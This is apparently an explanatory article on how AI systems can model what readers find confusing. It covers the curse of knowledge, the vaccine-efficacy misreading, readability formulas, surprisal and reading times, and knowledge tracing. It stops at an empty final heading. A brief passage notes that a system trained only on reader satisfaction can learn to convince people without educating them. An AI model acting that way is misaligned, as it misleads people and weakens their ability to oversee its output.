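# Modelling what people find confusing: how AI systems can keep explanations and generated content understandable

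## What the problem is and the terms it needs

A reader model is the part of an AI system that represents what a given person or audience knows and can follow. Any system that explains, teaches or reports the news needs at least a crude one to decide which words to define, which steps to spell out and what to omit. Most such systems today are large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. Developers then adapt them to answer questions and converse.

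Such a model holds more information about medicine or tax law than almost anyone who asks about them. This makes it useful for explaining these subjects, but it also makes explaining them hard, because the model has to predict where someone without that information will get confused. Human experts face the same task, and psychologists have found that they fail at it in fairly consistent ways.

### One trial, three readers

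Take a vaccine trial whose numbers loosely follow the Pfizer-BioNTech trial of 2020, with round group sizes. Researchers give 18,000 people the vaccine and another 18,000 a placebo, an injection with no active ingredient. Over the following months 8 people in the vaccinated group fall ill, and 162 in the placebo group. Because the groups are the same size, the ratio of the cases is also the ratio of the risks, and the vaccine's efficacy is

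efficacy = 1 − 8/162 ≈ 0.95

In other words, vaccinated people had about 95% fewer illnesses than unvaccinated people. A newspaper prints: "The vaccine is 95% effective."

A common error is to conclude that 5% of vaccinated people fall ill. In this trial that would be 900 people, but only 8 fell ill, or about 0.04%. If 900 had, that would be more than five times the 162 cases in the placebo group, and the vaccine would be making people ill. Readers can only notice this if they are told about the 162 cases. The 95% is a share of the illness in the placebo group, and the headline doesn't mention that group.

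Many people made this mistake about the real vaccines. Live Science's *COVID-19 vaccines* opened with a warning against it. Piero Olliaro, an infectious disease specialist at Oxford, corrected it in the *Lancet*. An ambiguous editorial in the same journal may have encouraged it, according to Reason's *Vaccines Are 100% Effective at Preventing COVID-19 Hospitalizations and Deaths*. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer told a writer for the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning that when he pointed out the error in the German media, he heard from clinic directors who did not seem to see what was wrong. *COVID-19 Anti-Vaccine Sentiments*, an analysis of social media comments, includes one from a person who reasoned that 5 in every 100 would still catch the virus, so the figure had to be 100%. Other commenters compared the 95% with the disease's survival rate of over 99%, as if both percentages measured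 the same thing.

Now consider what three readers need from an account of this trial.

A ten-year-old may not be comfortable with percentages and has probably never come across the idea of a comparison group. The explanation can leave out the percentage and say that scientists gave half of a huge crowd the real vaccine and the other half a pretend one, and that 162 people got ill in the pretend half and only 8 in the real half. The child may well ask why anyone would give a pretend vaccine, and explaining the reason would teach most of the lesson.

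An adult who hasn't studied statistics knows what a percentage is, but not what the 95% in "the vaccine is 95% effective" is a percentage of. A writer can explain in one sentence that for every 20 people who would have fallen ill without the vaccine, 19 stayed well.

A statistician needs neither of these, but she wants the margin of uncertainty around the 95%, the length of the follow-up and the trial's definition of a case. She will notice that only 8 vaccinated people fell ill, and that 12 cases would have lowered the efficacy to about 93%. She may also want the absolute reduction in risk, which is 154 fewer cases in 18,000 people, or a little under one percentage point.

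Difficulty is how likely a given group of readers is to misunderstand a text or get a question wrong, so it makes little sense to ask how difficult a text is without saying for whom. The headline contains no hard words, but the child doesn't understand it and probably knows that, the adult misreads it without noticing, and the statistician reads it correctly. A paragraph on confidence intervals would suit the statistician better and the other two much worse.

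Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, argue that the right explanation of an AI decision depends on which alternative the person had in mind. Suppose an image recogniser labels a picture an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, and someone asks why. Pointing to the colour answers them if they wondered why it was not another bird, such as a chickadee, but if they wondered why it was not denim trousers, they need to hear about the wings and beak. People often don't state this alternative, and it varies with their expertise, so the explainer has to guess it.

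### The curse of knowledge

The journalist who wrote the headline may have known what the 95% referred to, and so found the headline clear. People who know something tend to underestimate how hard it is for people who don't. Psychologists and economists call this the curse of knowledge.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measured the curse of knowledge using predictions of company earnings. They gave 51 business students reports on eight companies, with figures up to 1979, and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings per share. They then gave other students the same reports with the actual 1980 figures included, and asked them to guess the first group's average predictions. To guess well, these students had to ignore the 1980 figures, which the first group had not seen.

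They could not quite do so. The guesses landed between the first group's real prediction and the actual earnings, and the researchers described them with a simple formula:

guess = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (uninformed prediction)

A w of 0 means the guesser has ignored the extra information, and a w of 1 means the guesser treats everyone else as knowing it too. If the first group predicted $3.00 and the company earned $4.00, an informed student who guesses that the group predicted $3.50 has a w of one half. As a control, the researchers asked other students to guess the first group's predictions *without* seeing the 1980 figures. Their guesses showed no such bias, so the extra knowledge seems to have caused the bias in the informed students' guesses.

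One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, illustrates how this might happen. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report on it included, among much else, a remark that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and that the effect should shrink the next year. That remark stands out as the obvious clue if the reader already knows the 1980 figure, but otherwise it is one remark among many. Similarly, when an expert rereads her own explanation, the important sentence looks prominent to her because she already knows that it matters.

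Camerer and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They paid a dollar for every guess within 10% of the truth, but informed students still showed it. They told some students the right answer after each guess, but these students did no better than the rest. The bias fell by about half when informed students traded certificates whose value depended on the first group's predictions, apparently in part because the less biased traders were somewhat more active. The feedback result comes from 13 students with feedback and 19 without, over eight companies, so it suggests that a few corrections are not enough but is weak evidence that feedback never works.

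In a better-known demonstration, from the Stanford dissertation *The Rocky Road from Actions to Intentions*, Newton (1990) asked people to tap the rhythm of a famous song on a table while a listener tried to name it. According to Temple Law's *Brain Lessons*, listeners identified 3 songs out of 120, though the tappers had expected them to get half. Listeners heard only the taps, without the tune that the tappers heard in their heads.

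In the account that Tullis and Feder (2022) use, people judge what others know by weighing whatever cues they have, including whether they can answer the question themselves. That cue is reasonable among people of similar education. But a language model that can answer nearly every question in a school syllabus would learn almost nothing from it about which ones a pupil will get wrong. None of these experiments tested language models, and whether a model has the human bias or a different one is an empirical question.

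### The double illusion of transparency

Knowing the answer may not be the only reason people overestimate how clear they are. Keysar and Henly, in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), asked people to convey a particular meaning while saying ambiguous sentences aloud. The speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but the actual rate was 61%, according to the summary in Yudkowsky's *Illusion of Transparency*. Overhearers who also knew the intended meaning did not overestimate, expecting success 56% of the time. If that holds more widely, someone who knows the material but did not write the explanation may be a better judge of it than its author.

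Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, went on to describe a worse case, in which the listener's replies mislead the speaker as well. In *Double Illusion of Transparency* (2007) he recalls telling people in an online chat in 2002 that Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, was the secret of the universe. One listener took this up with enthusiasm and repeated it to others. When a sticking point came up, Yudkowsky went back to the prerequisites, then to the prerequisites of those, and finally to the theorem itself. The listener could not use it to work out how likely a fruit is to be a banana, given that it is yellow. He kept confusing this with how likely a banana is to be yellow. (Most bananas in a shop are yellow, but so are the lemons.)

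Yudkowsky describes making two mistakes. He assumed that his words conveyed his meaning to the listener. Then, when the listener repeated his sentences in a slightly different order, he assumed the listener meant what he would have meant by them. The second mistake is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to fix bad explanations by asking for feedback, because they can misunderstand the feedback in the same way. This is a single anecdote, told by one of the two people in it, but the pattern has also appeared under controlled conditions, at least for one-way speech. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau, Geipel and colleagues found that when speaker and listener both believed a message had got through, it had failed about half the time.

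### Comprehension, the feeling of understanding, and agreement

Agreeing with an explanation, feeling that you understand it and being able to solve the problem it covers often go together. Yudkowsky's listener agreed with him and seems to have felt that he understood, but could not do the problem.

Comprehension means being able to use what one has read, for instance to answer new questions about it correctly. Suppose that 2% of a town of 10,000 people would fall ill this winter without a vaccine, and a reader is asked how many will fall ill if everyone gets the vaccine that is 95% effective. The answer is about 10, because the vaccine prevents 95% of the 200 expected cases. A reader who believes that 5% of vaccinated people fall ill will answer 500. If asked what "95% effective" means, the same reader could easily repeat the phrase in a fluent sentence that doesn't show whether they understand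 it.

Weld and Bansal similarly suggest that an AI system is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in its input would change its output. This is less demanding than predicting the output itself, since someone may know that a factor raises a score without knowing the score, but it still requires the person to use the explanation.

The feeling of understanding is the reader's impression of having understood, and it can be wrong in either direction. The adult who misreads the headline feels no confusion, while a student who solves a problem correctly may still feel lost.

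Agreement is accepting the claim or the advice. A reader can understand the trial and still decline the vaccine, perhaps because her own risk is low. Another can accept it on his doctor's word while wrongly believing that 5% of the vaccinated fall ill. Weld and Bansal cite a finding by the psychologist Koehler that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think it more likely to be true, and one by Lombrozo that people prefer simple explanations even when a more complicated one is more probable. They ask whether an explanation should convince people or educate them. Training a system only on whether readers are satisfied or persuaded gives it no incentive to educate them when convincing them is easier.

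### The working loop

A system that adapts what it writes to its reader has six jobs, and it goes round them more than once:

1. Estimate the text's difficulty for readers of a given kind. "95% effective" is short and uses common words, so a crude estimate will call it easy.
2. Estimate what this reader knows. The evidence may be a long record of answers, the wording of a single question, or nothing beyond "readers of a daily newspaper".
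3. Choose a level. The target difficulty is the level of difficulty the system aims at for a given reader and purpose. A patient who must decide today and a student with an exam next month may know the same amount and still need different texts.
4. Write to that level.
5. Check whether the reader understood, with a question that calls for comprehension.
6. Update the estimates and go round again.

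Suppose the system tells an adult that the vaccine is 95% effective, asks about the town of 10,000, and gets the answer 500. That answer points to a particular misreading, in which the reader takes the 95% as a share of all vaccinated people, so the next version should bring in the placebo group. If hundreds of readers answer 500, the system's first estimate was wrong, and it should stop treating the headline as easy for adults.

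Errors in the early steps carry through to the later ones. A system that misjudges the reader may write an explanation that would work very well for a different reader, and only a real check at the fifth step will reveal the mistake. People also disagree about how broad a reader model has to be. One confined to vaccine trials would be much simpler than one that works for any subject and any reader.

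### Why this bears on AI safety

People can oversee an AI system only to the extent that its output is legible to them, meaning that they can follow and check it. This limits how much of a safeguard a person's approval is when the system proposes a treatment, a piece of software or an experiment.

Weld and Bansal describe a model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was highly accurate on test data, but it had learned that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk, which any physician would find odd. When the researchers checked, they found that the likely reason was that patients with asthma had been getting prompt and aggressive care. A hospital that relied on the model could have badly underestimated the danger to an untreated asthmatic. The accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. It was noticed because this type of model displays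 each factor's contribution as a separate graph, which a doctor can compare with what she knows.

That worked because the graphs suited their users. Weld and Bansal point out that the same display fails when users do not know what the factors mean, or when there are too many factors to take in. The designer has to predict which users will have these problems.

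## Estimating how hard a text is for a typical reader

The first job of a system that adapts its writing is to estimate how difficult a text is for a given kind of reader. The oldest automatic methods rely on things anyone could count by hand. The best known of them, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, needs only the lengths of words and sentences:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

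The result stands for an American school grade, so a text that scores 8 should suit a pupil of 13 or 14.

### Counting syllables

The formula began as a tool for the US Navy, whose training manuals were too hard for many of the people who had to use them. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test, which assigned each of them a school grade. They then took 18 passages from the manuals, removed every fifth word, and asked each participant to fill the gaps in nine of them. A passage counted as ninth-grade material, for example, if half of the participants who read at ninth-grade level filled at least 35% of its gaps correctly. Earlier research had found this score comparable to 75% on a multiple-choice test. The researchers then fitted equations that predict a passage's grade from word and sentence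 length, and described the results as "specifically for Navy use".

Long words tend to be rare and long sentences tend to be complicated, so the formula often gives a sensible answer. It goes wrong when short words make a hard sentence. "The old man the boat" has five words of one syllable each:

grade = 0.39 × 5 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59 = −1.84

The Flesch–Kincaid grade-level formula gives "The old man the boat" a score of −1.84. This is below first grade, and below even Dr. Seuss's *Green Eggs and Ham*, which scores −1.3 according to Wikipedia's *Flesch–Kincaid readability tests*. Yet the sentence often badly confuses readers. They read "the old man" as a noun phrase and expect a verb next, but get "the boat". The sentence only works if "the old" means old people and "man" is a verb meaning "crew". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence, because its opening leads readers towards a structure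 that the later words rule out. The formula can't detect this problem because it ignores word order, so "boat the man old the" also scores −1.84.

Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, tested such scores on 638 adults. They used 30 *Guardian* articles that language teachers had rewritten in simpler English, and tracked people's eye movements as they read some paragraphs in the original and others in the simpler version. Comparing two versions of the same passage keeps the topic constant. Native speakers read the simpler versions about 12 milliseconds a word faster, and people who had learned English as a second language about 32 milliseconds faster. The researchers then checked how well 20 scoring methods predicted this gain in speed, including Flesch–Kincaid, commercial systems that schools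 use, and ratings from leading language models.

All of them did poorly. Simple properties of the words, such as length and frequency, did better in most cases, and surprisal, which is calculated from the probabilities a language model assigns to the words, tended to do best. Asking a language model how readable a passage is gave worse predictions than surprisal. The comparison is a little unfair to the older formulas, because their inventors fitted them to comprehension tests rather than reading speed. Rudolf Flesch, whose earlier formula the Navy researchers adapted, wrote in 1948 that data on how easily adults read would be far better, but that nobody had any.

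### Surprisal and reading times

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Halving the probability adds one bit. According to surprisal theory, the effort needed to read a word is proportional to its surprisal.

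Psychologists traditionally estimated word probabilities by asking people to guess the next word. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) describe a set of sentences that share a phrase, such as "she has to wear glasses". When the opening strongly hinted at the target word, as a mention of terrible eyesight does for "glasses", about 91% of people guessed it, which makes its surprisal 0.14 bits. When the opening gave no such hint, about 1% did, which makes it 6.6 bits. With 40 to 90 guesses per sentence, this method cannot distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million. A language model assigns a probability to every word in any text.

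Researchers test surprisal against two kinds of reading time. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and the computer records the time between presses. In eye-tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word and when they jump back. Researchers first predict these times from each word's length, frequency and position, then add surprisal and measure how much the predictions improve. They call this improvement the "fit" between the language model and human readers.

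Nair and Oh compared surprisals from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with surprisals estimated from human guesses. GPT-2's surprisals were better predictors on four of six measures of reading time. To find out why, they degraded GPT-2's probabilities in various ways. Its advantage came partly from the finer resolution of its probabilities, and partly from its ability to distinguish words with similar meanings and to assign accurate probabilities to rare words. Whether readers make such fine distinctions is an open question, so a good fit to reading times doesn't establish that readers expect the same words that the model rates as probable.

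### Why better models came to fit readers worse

For some years, language models that predicted the next word more accurately also fitted reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, describe how this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022 on. They plotted a wide range of models against two sets of reading times, one from self-paced reading of stories and articles and one from eye-tracking of newspaper editorials. In both, the fit improves with accuracy up to a point and then declines. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) cites work that tested whether this happened because the larger models had seen the test texts during training. The reversal persisted after researchers filtered those texts out.

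Oh and Linzen argue that the newer models predict words that no ordinary reader could, and that one of the two causes is the models' long-term memory. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion and forgets much less of what it has processed. Consider the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Suppose a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/2, which is a surprisal of 1 bit. For a reader who doesn't know the fact, Tupelo is one of about a thousand possible American towns, which is a surprisal of about 10 bits. Judging by the model's surprisal, the reader should pass over the name easily, but she may stop to wonder where Tupelo is.

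Using surprisal without any correction is close to the curse of knowledge, because it assumes that the reader knows whatever the model has stored. In the formula from the experiment on company earnings, this amounts to setting w to 1.

Oh and Linzen acknowledge that the evidence for this cause is mostly correlational. Models assign much lower surprisal to proper names than reading times would suggest, and the gap is wider for larger models. They also cite a study of experts in fields such as biology and physics. Training a model on some textbooks from the field improved its fit to these readers, but training it on too many made the fit worse.

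The other cause is short-term memory. Most language models have direct access to every earlier word in the text, even thousands of words back, while people forget. When a passage repeats, a model can assign its words probabilities close to 1, but people reading it again don't speed up nearly as much as perfect recall would allow. Readers also struggle to work out that the rat ate the malt in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", but the models' probabilities don't reflect this. The probabilities also imply only mild difficulty in garden-path sentences.

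Oh and Linzen propose several remedies. Developers could train models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, or reward a model for near misses, so that other cities share some of Tupelo's probability. They could also flatten the probabilities after training, which has already improved the fit in one study, or erase facts that most readers don't know. To limit the model's short-term memory, they could make earlier words fade, or return to an older type of network that compresses everything so far into a fixed-size summary. Before erasing facts, though, developers would have to find out which ones most readers lack, and a reader model is largely meant to provide that information.

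*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) raises a more basic objection. For any pattern of reading times, someone can construct a language model whose surprisals reproduce it, so the theory predicts nothing without an independent reason to choose one model over another. The usual reason was that the best model of text should also be the best model of the reader, and the reversal refuted that. On this view, a researcher who adjusts a model's memory and training data until its surprisals match reading times has not confirmed that surprisal causes the effort. A developer who only needs forecasts can still use the adjusted model, provided it also works for new readers and new texts.

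### How much context readers use

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a simpler account of the reversal. They argue that reading times in ordinary prose mostly follow shallow statistics like those an n-gram model uses. An n-gram model predicts a word from only the few words before it, by counting how often that sequence occurs in a large collection of text. A two-word model, for example, would estimate how likely "boat" is after "the" from how often "the boat" occurs, whatever came earlier.

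The argument rests partly on timing. A reader's eyes usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain has to start planning the next eye movement well before that time is up. It probably hasn't finished fitting the previous word into the sentence by then.

They tested the idea on eye-tracking data from the Provo Corpus, in which 84 people read 55 short passages (by Nair and Oh's count), and from another collection in which 14 people read a whole novel. On Provo, single-word and two-word counts correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened as sequences got longer. They then followed three families of language models through training. The more closely a model's surprisals matched two-word counts, the more closely they matched the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it. The correlation between these two measures of fit was 0.97 to 0.99. Models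 learn these simple statistics early in training, and their fit to readers starts to fall roughly when they move beyond them.

These are correlations too, and Michaelov and Levy don't claim that people use only neighbouring words. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) reports results that point the other way, with GPT-2 fitting reading times best when it had the longest context. A medium-sized GPT-2 also did better than the small one on the native-speaker part of the eye-tracking data that Gruteke Klein and colleagues used, although most earlier work had favoured the small one. The point at which a model becomes too good therefore seems to vary with the readers and the texts, so one small model may not suit every audience.

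### Garden paths and nested clauses

Ordinary prose contains few sentences with difficult structures, so a model can fit ordinary prose well and still fail on those sentences. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) look at sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef." Readers assume that the girl is feeding the lamb until they reach "was" and realise that someone fed lamb to her. Inserting "who was" after "girl" removes the ambiguity.

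In self-paced reading data from 2,000 people, omitting "who was" made sentences ambiguous and slowed readers by over 300 milliseconds across a later "was" and the two words after it. For GPT-2, the surprisal of those three words is about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous version. Each bit adds about 2 milliseconds in ordinary sentences, so surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds. The observed delay is nearly 40 times as long. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a 300-millisecond delay would require 150 extra bits, which would make the words about 10⁴⁵ times less probable in the ambiguous version.

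One possible reason, which Oh and Linzen also suggest, is that a language model can keep several readings of a sentence open at once, whereas a person commits to one. Timkey and colleagues tested this with models that build explicit grammatical analyses, limiting how many analyses a model kept, from 1,000 down to 1. Tighter limits generally increased the predicted delay, but it remained far too small, even when they removed every correct analysis and left only the wrong one. They conclude that the delay probably includes a separate process, in which the reader notices the misreading and goes back to repair it. If so, changing how many analyses a model keeps won't be enough to predict the delay. A system would do better to search for the ambiguity directly, especially when two extra words can remove it.

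Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTURALCOST*, found a similar gap in unambiguous sentences. They wrote 450 sentences, most of which varied what came between a subject and its verb, and measured how long 475 people took to read them at their own pace. For sentences built like these, the table shows the extra reading time at the verb "leaves", compared with "The violinist leaves the stage", and the range of delays predicted from four language models' surprisals.

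| Words between "The violinist" and "leaves" | Observed delay (ms) | Predicted delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| in the large orchestra | 22 | −1.8 to 1.0 |
| that followed the conductor | 49 | −2.1 to 0.0 |
| that the conductor followed | 93 | −1.4 to 2.0 |
| that followed the conductor that worked in the orchestra | 14 | −3.2 to −0.2 |
| that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed | 63 | −0.9 to 1.7 |

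Across all words in the sentences, surprisal correlated with reading time at 0.51 to 0.53 for every model. When four words separated the verb from its subject, the correlation at the verb fell to between 0.31 and 0.39 for neural networks and to about 0.15 for n-gram models. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. N-gram statistics may describe ordinary reading well, but they are nearly useless where a reader has to connect a verb to a distant subject. A high average correlation can hide this weakness because most words in a text don't require that connection.

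Other measurements from inside a model may recover part of what surprisal misses. Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, compared clauses like "that called the residents" with "that the residents called". People read "called" more slowly in the second, but its surprisal was about the same in both. Energy, a quantity their network lowers step by step as it processes each word, differed between the two clauses, but only at one of the two steps they examined. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, found that people read a word more slowly if the model's prediction of it keeps changing until late in the computation, even when its final surprisal is the same. Including this measure improved predictions of reading speed only slightly, and the gain varied considerably between sets of readers.

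### Predictable prose that people cannot follow

A language model's long-term memory can make official letters seem easier to read than they are. In *Glitter*, Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2025) built a tool that colours each word of a document by its surprisal, to help Czech authorities write more clearly. When they ran an administrative decision through GPT-2, stock phrases such as "submit all required documentation within the prescribed time limits" came out as highly predictable, because GPT-2 had processed a great deal of legal text. A person who has never dealt with the authority may still not know which documents it requires or when the time limit starts.

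Černý and colleagues suggest treating very predictable stretches as a warning sign in such documents. That might work for legal boilerplate, but "once upon a time" is also very predictable, and children understand it easily. Low surprisal means that the model was trained on a lot of similar text, but the reader may not have seen any. Černý and colleagues have so far only demonstrated the tool and examined some documents by hand, without testing it on readers.

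### Reading fluently and missing the point

All the reading times in this section measure effort, which is only loosely related to comprehension. An adult can misread the headline "The vaccine is 95% effective" without pausing at any word. The headline doesn't mention the placebo group, and a measure that scores each word can't capture difficulty caused by missing information.

Fast reading can be a sign of confusion. In the violinist sentences, people read the verb faster after two nested clauses than after one, which no model predicted. Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that the first clause may have prepared readers for the second. Some readers may also have lost track of the violinist and stopped trying to connect her to the verb. These explanations cannot be tested with the available data because a software error left only each person's overall comprehension score, without the answers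 for individual sentences.

Readability scores and surprisal can help developers find words and sentences that are likely to slow readers down, including in AI-generated text. To estimate comprehension, developers need questions about the content, which they can put to real readers or to a language model answering in their place.

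## Tracking what one reader already knows

A single wrong answer doesn't show whether the question was hard or the person knows little about the subject. Since 1960, test designers have had a method for separating the two using many people's answers to the same questions.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The method is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives every person a number for ability and every question a number for difficulty, and predicts the answer from the gap between them:

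P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if their ability is one point higher and 27% if it is one point lower. The question about the town of 10,000, where 200 people would fall ill without the vaccine and about 10 with it, might have a difficulty of 1. An adult with an ability of 0 would then have a 27% chance of answering correctly, and a statistician with an ability of 4 would have a 95% chance.

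Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so a program has to estimate them from a table of who answered what. To compare two questions, A and B, it can ignore everyone who got both right or both wrong and count the people who got only one right. According to the model, ability cancels out of the expected ratio:

(people with only A right) / (people with only B right) = exp(difficulty of B − difficulty of A)

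If 60 people got only A right and 20 got only B right, B is harder than A by ln 3, or about 1.1 points, however strong or weak these people were. The same calculation compares two people, using the questions that only one of them got right. The answers determine only differences, so the program has to pick a zero point, which is often the average difficulty.

Once the program has the questions' difficulties, a person's most likely ability is the value at which the model's expected score equals their actual score. Someone who gets two right out of three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 has an estimated ability of about 0.8. Someone who gets all three right has no finite estimate, because a higher ability always fits the answers slightly better. To produce a finite estimate in that case, the program needs an assumption about how able people generally are.

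### New readers and new questions

When a reader or a question is new, a system has no earlier answers to use, which developers call the cold-start problem. For a new reader, the system usually starts with the average for similar people and adjusts its estimate sharply after the first few answers. For a new question, developers can try it on a sample of people or predict its difficulty from its wording. They can also have a language model answer as a simulated student, but this is a poor substitute for real people so far. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) found in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* that simulated students tend to drop a misconception after almost any correction, relevant or not.

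Published accuracy figures can hide the cold-start problem. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of predicting pupils' answers on a mathematics platform, but made no predictions for each pupil's first ten questions. Their figures therefore don't measure accuracy for people who give fewer than ten answers, such as someone who reads a newspaper article or asks an assistant one question about a vaccine.

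### Updating after each answer

The Rasch model treats ability as fixed, which is reasonable during a test but not during a lesson. Knowledge tracing updates its estimate of what a learner knows after each answer. Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed the classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, for tutoring software in the 1990s. It divides a subject into skills, assumes a learner either has or lacks each one, and tracks the probability that the learner has it.

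In the vaccine example, the skill might be understanding that the 95% compares vaccinated people with a comparison group. The system asks about the town of 10,000 and then explains the answer. It needs four numbers, which developers usually estimate from many earlier learners:

- The prior is the probability that the reader already has the skill, here 0.40.
- The slip rate is the chance that a reader who has the skill still answers wrongly, perhaps through an arithmetic mistake, here 0.10.
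- The guess rate is the chance that a reader who lacks the skill answers correctly anyway, here 0.20.
- The learning rate is the chance that a reader who lacks the skill picks it up from this question and its explanation, here 0.15.

Suppose the reader gives the correct answer. A reader could have got there by having the skill and not slipping, or by lacking it and guessing well. Bayes's theorem gives the share of the total that comes from having the skill:

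P(has skill, given a correct answer) = (0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

The reader then sees the explanation, and there is a 15% chance that it teaches the skill to someone who still lacks it:

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79

If the reader answers wrongly instead, the two steps are:

P(has skill, given a wrong answer) = (0.40 × 0.10) / (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.04 / 0.52 ≈ 0.08

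0.08 + 0.92 × 0.15 ≈ 0.22

The result becomes the prior for the next question. A second correct answer would raise 0.79 to about 0.95.

The common form of the method uses the same learning rate for every reader, so one who skips the explanation gets as much credit as one who studies it. It also ignores which wrong answer the reader gave. Someone who answers 500 has misread the 95%, while someone who answers 200 has left out the vaccine. They need different explanations, but the estimate falls to 0.08 for both.

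### What neural networks add

Deep knowledge tracing, introduced in 2015, replaces the four numbers with a neural network trained on the answer histories of thousands of pupils. After each answer, the network produces a probability for every skill at once, so it can learn, without anyone specifying the link, that trouble with fractions predicts trouble with percentages.

Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, compared such a network with Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, on about 450,000 answers by American school pupils. They measured how often each model gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 0.50. The network scored 0.83, while Llama scored 0.69 before training on the same data and 0.77 after. The network trained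 in under a minute, while Llama took 198 hours on much more powerful hardware. The network also made fewer errors early in each pupil's record, when there is least evidence about the pupil.

Hooshyar and colleagues also counted how often an estimate moved the wrong way, falling after a correct answer or rising after a wrong one. This happened in 50% of updates for the original Llama, 45% for the trained version and 41% for the network. Even 41% looks bad, though some of these moves may be legitimate. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a wrong answer can lower the estimate from 0.10 to 0.01, and the explanation then raises it to 0.16, which is higher than before the question.

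Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a similar ranking. Three small specialised models predicted 72% to 73% of answers correctly. Prompted language models that followed the answer format got 59% to 66.5% right, and a baseline that ignored the individual pupil also reached 66.5%. A one-billion-parameter Llama did much better after training on the pupils' answers, reaching 71%. The researchers estimated that a year of predictions for 100,000 pupils would cost under $2 with a specialised model and between about $1,200 and $25,000 with the language models.

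These comparisons used small or older language models and made them answer in one word, without reasoning first. They also gave the language models little chance to use subject knowledge. Hooshyar and colleagues identified each exercise only by a number and the name of a skill. Bhattacharyya and colleagues supplied the full text, but tested on the same questions that the specialised models had trained on. When a new question appears, a language model can at least process its wording, while a model that identifies questions only by number has no information about it.

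### A record that people can read

A teacher can redo a Bayesian update by hand, and can object that a guess rate of 0.20 is too low for a question with two options. The network that Hooshyar and colleagues trained compresses a pupil's record into 128 numbers, none of which has a meaning on its own. A teacher can read the network's output, but the reasons for it are much harder to work out. Tutors built on language models may not keep a separate estimate of what the pupil knows. *DeepTutor* (2026) points out that these tutors cover more subjects and converse more flexibly than older tutoring systems, but often put less emphasis on an explicit learner model that people can inspect.

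In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), Berthon and van der Schaar propose keeping the estimate in ordinary language. One language model turns a pupil's answers into a short written summary, and another predicts further answers from that summary alone. The predictions become less accurate if the summary leaves out something important, so developers can use their accuracy to train the first model. A summary could record that a reader "takes the 95% as a share of all vaccinated people", which a single probability can't express. A teacher can also correct the summary or add to it.

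The researchers tested the idea partly on artificial pupils whose knowledge they had specified in advance. One pupil could add, subtract and multiply but failed at division, carrying in addition, negative numbers and anything involving a 6. A conventional model gave the pupil a score for each operation, such as 0.53 for subtraction. The written summary included the trouble with negative results and listed multiplying by 6 or 7 as a possible problem, but it missed the carrying errors and described subtraction as a whole as a weakness.

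Writing the summary is harder than predicting answers from it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted 98% of an artificial pupil's answers when given a perfect description of that pupil. For real pupils, GPT-5 predicted 71% of answers from the full record and 68% from its own summary. These pupils got about 68% of questions right on average, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well as using the summary. Training the second model improved the results, and on one of the two real datasets the combination ranked pupils' answers better than any of the 14 conventional methods tested. The method assumes that a pupil's knowledge stays constant while the system collects evidence, so it suits a single session better than a school year.

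Hooshyar and colleagues recommend combining a specialised model that tracks the pupil with a language model that writes the explanations. This makes sense for a course with thousands of recorded answers, but most reading and conversation leave no such record.

### When there are no test questions

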